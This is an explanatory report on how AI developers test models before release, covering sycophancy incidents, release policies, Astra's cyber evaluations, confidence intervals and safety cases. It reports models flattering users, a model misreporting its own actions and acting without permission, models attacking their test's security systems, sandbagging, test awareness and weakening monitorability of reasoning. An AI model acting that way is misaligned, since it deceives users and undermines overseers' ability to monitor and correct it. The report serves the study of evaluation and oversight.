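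In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, had generally looked good. A small group of users had tried the update in an A/B test, a comparison of two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response.

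That response was a poor guide because people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Sycophantic replies were therefore likely to score well in the A/B test, even though they made the update harmful. A larger test using the same measures could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

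OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the model's sycophancy, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so most users had no chance to agree to a trial. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions that people had made with the new one's encouragement.

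OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users volunteer for an earlier test stage in some cases.

Companies may release AI products early if they can easily withdraw them, just as cheap patching encourages early release in the economic models. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes large technology companies pulling AI features within days of launch.

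Gradual declines in quality can take much longer to identify. In August 2025, a change to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Anthropic reversed the change. A fault in its coding agent, Claude Code, was harder to find. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. But a bug kept clearing it for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026).

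Anthropic reports that the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by its own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Two other faults also contributed to about two months of complaints, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three. Users can easily mistake an assistant's forgetting for difficulty with a hard task, so even many complaints may not identify the fault.

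Models that act on a user's behalf give developers more reason to find faults before release, because users can't report an action they don't know about, and withdrawing a model wouldn't recover a file it had deleted. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model had become worse in two respects. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and that it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

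## How do AI developers decide that a model is ready?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, but AI developers' written release policies mainly concern what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The leading developers share a basic rule, which is to test a model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with a capability threshold, and release the model only with the safeguards that its level of ability requires.

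Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. It can release a model below that threshold with ordinary protections. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the weights. A model is ready when its safeguards are strong enough for its abilities, so the developer has to test both.

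### Three release policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

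Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best tools available, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. It also judges whether the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendation.

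Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the company's main risk assessment on a regular schedule instead of tying it to releases. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

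Anthropic's version of the shared rule is now weaker in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It must instead explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

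Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The company can skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The framework also sets alert thresholds below its critical ones, so that the company gets a warning before a model becomes dangerous. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify that function. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section on governance "thin".

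| Developer | What triggers testing | What ends it | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A frontier model planned for release, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how people can use a model | The advisory group considers the evidence sufficient | Leadership, after the group's recommendation | A board committee oversees the decision |
| Anthropic | A Risk Report falls due, or a model is significantly more capable or risky | The two officers accept the assessment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports |
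| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in ability | The governance function accepts the remaining risk | The governance function | Not specified |

The board and the Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, normally learn of Anthropic's decision after the two officers have made it. The officers need approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

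### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

If a model writes one working attack, testers know that it can. Failures, however many, are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, a better tool or more attempts might succeed. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The zero-failure bound doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used.

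Even experienced testers can miss simple techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model appears to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's testers must either find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

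As models get closer to a capability threshold, developers find it harder to rule out that a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it reported that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required a report on the risk that the model might pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

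### Applying safeguards without a final answer

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can apply stronger safeguards instead of continuing to test for it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it released the model under its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. These protections include tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

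OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity later that year, planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Whether testing first saves money depends on how likely the model is to have the ability. Suppose a conclusive study would cost $2 million, and the safeguards would cost $5 million, including business lost when they block harmless requests. Testing first costs $2 million, plus $5 million if the model has the ability. If the chance of that is 40%, testing first costs $4 million on average, less than applying the safeguards at once. If the chance is 80%, it costs $6 million on average, so applying the safeguards without the study is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 60%.

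Skipping the study makes sense more often than this example suggests, for two reasons. Many studies are inconclusive, so the developer may pay for both the study and the safeguards without learning whether the safeguards were necessary. Safeguards also cost less once a developer has built them, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. If the safeguards in the example cost only $2 million, testing first could never be cheaper.

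The developer still doesn't know how capable the model is. A model just short of the High threshold gets the same safeguards as one well beyond it, though the second could do much more harm if those safeguards fail. The developer must also rule out that the model has reached the next threshold, and it has a poorer baseline for judging how far the following model has advanced. It also has to test the safeguards, because a filter that attackers can easily evade gives little protection however capable the model is.

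The approach works best when stronger safeguards are already available. A developer that can't rule out that a model has reached its highest threshold may not have strong enough safeguards ready. In this case, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

### The decision to release Astra

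On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and assessments by experts. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

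These precautions delayed work and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that a significant number of computing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A large training run for future versions of Astra did not restart until August 28.

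Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training because they were already public, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

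Experts also tested Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The previously unknown flaws are much better evidence of the model's ability than the perfect score, because it can't have memorized them. But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published account describes only the browser, the operating system and V8. OpenAI had to judge whether success against these systems showed a more general ability, and it took the cautious view that it did.

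OpenAI released the model two days later, after concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers, and it made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. Monitors could stop the model if it appeared to be taking unauthorized actions.

OpenAI supported its conclusion partly with two comparisons. In tests that used jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, the models had very hard tasks but could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

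Both results are improvements, but neither shows that the safeguards are strong enough. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the September 1 account doesn't give the refusal rate that Astra had to reach. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI would then depend on its other safeguards to stop the attack. The account also omits the number of tests in which Astra could have attacked the security systems. By the rule of three, even if Astra made no attacks in 100 tests, its true attack rate could still be about 3%.

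One of the other safeguards may have become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behaviour. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), the system card released with the model reports a real decline in how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning. The September 1 account describes the monitoring but doesn't mention this decline.

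It is also unclear who made the decision and which standard they applied. The September 1 account doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board committee, and it gives no results from the government agencies and safety organizations that OpenAI had planned to involve. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on August 18. The account describes the two dangers that the safeguards must cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI could argue that this description amounts to the Critical standard its framework requires, but outsiders can't check whether Astra met that standard without knowing what results were required.

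OpenAI continued to revise its tests after releasing Astra. On September 22, it added a note to the model's system card saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and included Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026).

### When is a new model close enough to an old one?

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones. Repeating every expert study for each one would be slow and would usually produce the same result. All three policies therefore allow less testing when a new model is similar enough to one the developer has already assessed.

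When OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distills a model below the High threshold (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), it doesn't ordinarily require additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable. Someone therefore has to notice the increase before the full tests begin.

Google DeepMind describes a screening step for deciding whether a model needs a new full assessment. After a round of post-training, which adapts a model already trained on a large body of data, its staff compare checkpoints with the last version that was fully assessed. They consider the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run a shorter version of the tests for dangerous abilities. The model needs a new full assessment only if it has become materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons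 for considering its risks acceptable.

Small gains add up, so it matters which earlier version a developer compares a new model with. Twelve updates that each improved a model by 5% would together improve it by about 80%. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one might never see a step large enough to require a full assessment. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one.

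General benchmarks can still miss a large gain in one dangerous skill. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants break into computer systems built for practice. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming, scored 76%, according to Axios.

Such jumps also make alert thresholds hard to set. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous at a score of 80%, runs the full tests every six months, and expects scores to rise by three points a month. An alert at 62% would leave just enough room for the 18-point gain expected between tests. But if scores rose as fast as OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores did, about 16 points a month, a score just below the alert would pass 80% in little more than a month. Google DeepMind plans to test more often or adjust its alerts if progress makes the margin too small, but it has to detect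 the faster progress in time.

A model with no new abilities can still behave worse than its predecessor, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did. Developers therefore need separate tests of behaviour for every update, including those too small to require a new assessment under their policies.

The same model can also become riskier in a different product. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do something harmful than a chatbot that waits for questions. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Deciding whether a change is that significant again requires judgment, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

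### Do the policies say when to stop?

None of the three policies sets a minimum number of testing hours, testers or attempts, or a minimum level of statistical confidence in the results. They are more specific about what a developer must do after finding a dangerous ability than about how thoroughly it must look for one.

OpenAI comes closest to a stopping rule. Every covered model must complete the automated tests, which is a completion rule, and the company sets the warning scores in advance, which is an evidence rule. But OpenAI chooses the tests, and its advisory group can look beyond the scores when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also resemble an evidence rule, but if a model reaches one and the company judges that it is still far from dangerous, the company's response may include changing the threshold. Anthropic publishes its Risk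 Reports on a fixed schedule, but it can release models between them.

Anthropic's earlier policies were more specific. The first version, from 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations, called for testers to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and a dangerous level. Anthropic removed or loosened these requirements in 2024. It said that the three-month interval had led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones, that specific methods could quickly become outdated, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence.

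These are good reasons not to fix every detail, but specific rules make it easier to see when a developer breaks them. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their methods. The delay probably improved the results, and the company judged the risk minimal, but it could identify the breach only because its policy had set a deadline. It is much harder to tell when a developer has broken a requirement to make a significant effort.

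The same problem affects tests of safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, approves of the general direction of OpenAI's measures against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

A developer that needs stronger safeguards only after finding a dangerous ability can save money by testing carelessly. A team that tries one weak prompt may find nothing and conclude that ordinary protections are enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and weak tests would not have supported that case convincingly. The current version keeps a similar standard in its industry recommendations, which call for developers to make a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate.

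Outside reviewers could also judge whether the testing was thorough enough, but the policies seldom require this. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when suitable ones are available and it thinks a release warrants deeper testing. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. It also commissions a compliance review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether it tested its models enough.

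## How is confidence measured and reported?

The people who approve a release rarely run the tests themselves. They see a summary, which can leave out the reasons for doubting a result.

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

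The higher estimates came from records of failures. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 24. Some of those rockets were new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and a little under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. For the main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

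The managers had much weaker evidence. NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets didn't apply, because with a crew on board "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. The officials also cited past successes, but the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the Challenger accident. By the zero-failure bound, 24 safe flights rule out only loss rates above about 12%.

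A correct measurement can mislead people if it has the wrong label. On a space shuttle flight before the Challenger accident, hot gas eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Feynman took the erosion as a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

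NASA also changed what it counted as a failure. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

### What should a test result include?

A decision-maker needs an estimate, a range around it, an account of how hard the testers tried, and a list of what they didn't test.

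Suppose an AI model passes 90 of 100 tasks. The estimate is 90%, but a model with a true pass rate of 85% could get the same score by luck. To find the range, a statistician looks for every true rate p that would make a score of 90% unsurprising. Scores vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 - p)/100), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The ends of the range are therefore the solutions of

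(0.9 - p)² = 1.96² × p(1 - p)/100

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true pass rate. With 360 passes in 400 tasks, the interval would be about half as wide, from 87% to 93%.

This calculation assumes that the task results are independent. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five about each of 20 documents. A model that misreads a document may get all five wrong. If the five results for each document always matched, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and 18 passes out of 20 gives an interval from 70% to 97%. Usually the results match only partly, so statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions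 count as about 33, and the interval runs from 75% to 96%.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so they cannot be treated as fully independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an average score of 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task 15 times. If all 1,335 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 68%. If every run of a task had the same outcome, there would be only 89 independent results, and the interval would run from 55% to 74%. Repeating the tasks gives a more precise estimate of how the model does on those 89 tasks, but much less information about how it would do on others like them.

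A confidence interval also doesn't show how hard the testers tried. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on the same test when Anthropic set it to use less effort. Scores also vary with the scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. In one test of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. A developer that reports a low score for a dangerous ability should therefore describe the settings and tools its testers used, and what happened when they tried others.

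### Two estimates from METR

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, even though METR used 170 tasks. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since a different set could have produced a quite different estimate. METR can compare models more confidently than it can measure any one model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score. It had estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for the earlier GPT-5, and judged the new model a modest improvement.

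The estimate also depends on how much reliability a user needs. The task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time was only about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes.

METR then looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model. It gave the model its largest computing budget so far and saw little benefit from the later part of that budget. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, well inside the original range. METR also listed what it had not assessed, including the model's alignment, its potential for misuse and its ability to persuade people. Some of METR's conclusions relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified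 them.

The same kind of test gave no usable figure for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke the rules in some attempts, and METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of the disputed attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
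| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Eleven thousand hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval in the first row shows only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule. If METR had published only that row, readers might have concluded that the true value was almost certainly below 40 hours. As with NASA's turbine blades, changing what counted as a failure changed the result far more than ordinary sampling error would.

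METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and relied less on its own measurement than it did for its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### How does a safety case work?

A confidence interval describes one measurement, but a release decision usually depends on several kinds of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), six industries in the United Kingdom use the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the method's history in safety-critical industries and re-examines its foundations for advanced AI.

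Suppose the payroll company wants to add an AI assistant that answers workers' questions about their pay. A short safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the assistant will not show one worker's pay to another.
- Argument: the assistant can show only the records it can open, and the login system lets it open only those of the worker who is asking.
- Evidence: testers logged in as ordinary workers and tried 3,000 times to get someone else's pay. Every attempt failed.
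- Doubt: managers can open their whole team's records, and no tester logged in as a manager.

The company could then test managers' accounts, or release the assistant only to ordinary workers and narrow the claim to match. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats this kind of limit, called the scope, as one of a safety case's four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence.

Writing out the case also shows how much each part contributes. Three thousand failed attempts to make the assistant reveal another worker's pay support a leak rate below about 1 in 1,000, but the claim is that it will never do so. The rest of the support has to come from the login system, so reviewers should spend most of their time on it.

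Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call such doubts defeaters. A defeater may contradict the claim, for instance if a worker in a trial did see a colleague's pay. It may discredit the evidence, for instance if the testers' log is incomplete. Or it may show that genuine evidence doesn't support the claim, for instance if the testers used a version with stricter login settings. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking outsiders to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

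Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a similar structure, with numbered claims and the evidence for each. According to METR's (2026) review, one claim is that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. The first claim gives little assurance without the second, because a model that could hide its goals would also produce no evidence of them. Stating both lets a reviewer check the weaker one separately.

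### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A developer can also use a safety case to decide whether to continue training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

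On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for making such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

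*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers the model's alignment training, the isolation of its working environment, and live monitoring. A team member who did not write the case then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, and OpenAI also plans to pause it if a new problem could invalidate the case.

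The dissent report is the most useful part of this process because it makes someone responsible for finding doubts, but it works only if that person feels free to write a damaging one. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases program. Their letter gives one side of a disputed story, but an outsider reading a mild dissent report could not tell whether its author had found few problems or had been afraid to describe them.

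The process that Bu describes also specifies who must be convinced, but not how confident they have to be.

### Should confidence be a number?

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a safety case, an argument that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the part is the product of the confidence in each. Seven components at 95% each give 0.95^7, or about 70%. To reach 95% for the part, each component needs about 99.3%.

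The researchers also used a method that adds up each component's chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.7% for each of seven components, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 5%, whether or not they are independent. Each component therefore again requires 99.3% confidence. The researchers doubt that developers could reach that level where a component depends on predicting future events, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components.

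Separate arguments for the same claim could increase confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But two arguments that rely on the same test can fail together, just as separately written programs can contain the same mistake.

A developer who expresses confidence as a number can compare two versions of an argument, find the doubt that matters most, and decide when further work is no longer worthwhile. Numbers also make disagreement visible. If NASA's engineers and managers had all called the loss of a shuttle "unlikely", nobody would have noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

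The main objection to reporting confidence as a number is false precision. A reader may take "97% confident" for a measurement when it is the average of a few experts' guesses. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that people who proposed methods for quantifying confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on past cases. Some of the methods could give implausible results. In another study they cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gained confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one had a positive view.

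Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the approach that Barrett and colleagues used, put little weight on the absolute figures it produces for a whole argument. They recommend using the figures only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument needs more work. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the initial estimates more reproducible by having language models act as the experts. This may make the answers more consistent, but the models could repeat the same mistake each time.

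The objection is strongest when a single figure combines judgments that nobody can check, and much weaker for a test with a known number of trials or a judgment that comes with a range and a reason. An estimate such as "between 1% and 10%, in the judgment of six engineers who reviewed the design" is vague, but it isn't falsely precise, and later events can show whether such judgments tend to be right.

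### How do developers describe confidence in words?

Developers often summarize their findings in system cards with words instead of numbers, and readers can interpret those words differently. If one executive takes "unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of a serious failure and another takes it to mean 20%, both could approve the same report. Over ten independent releases, however, the first would expect about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the second about an 89% chance.

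"Unlikely" is more informative when readers can see the reasoning behind it. METR judged that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold in the six months after its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment. It supported this with a forecast that, even on an aggressive projection, the agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. Readers could dispute that forecast or check it later. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic calls models trained under its current practices "unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. That judgment is harder to check because Anthropic gives no probability or forecast with it.

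The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so a developer could use it for a 1% chance or a 60% chance. In a release policy, it can trigger action, as when Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. Elsewhere it may only be a caveat. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend of AI progress, but made its forecast assuming none would occur.

The opposite phrase, "rule out", can also cover very different evidence. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic describes how it ruled out that the model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The decision would have been easy if the model had scored below levels set in advance, but it had roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future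 tools, although some thought it might come close with powerful enough ones. A reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that the evidence had shifted from test scores to opinion.

The weight of a "no evidence" result depends on how likely the test was to find a problem if one existed. The UK AI Security Institute found no instances of Opus 4.6 sabotaging safety research, and Anthropic published the result with the institute's caveats: the model might recognize the test, sabotage might be extremely rare, and the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios. METR found no evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately underperformed, but said that it had only weak evidence for this conclusion and was less confident than it would like to be.

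OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Readers can tell from this which safeguards OpenAI chose, but not how likely it thought the models were to have reached the threshold. OpenAI also writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Readers can assess that claim only if they know how much risk remains and how much OpenAI considers acceptable.

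### When an evaluator gives no verdict

An evaluator can also decline to draw a conclusion. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and stated that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

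Apollo could have truthfully reported only that it had found no egregious misalignment, but many readers would have taken that as a reason for confidence. Anthropic published the summary, which Apollo had co-written and endorsed. Apollo's decision left a gap in the outside testing, but Anthropic still released the model based on other evidence, including its own tests and those of the UK institute.

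### Who controls what evaluators publish?

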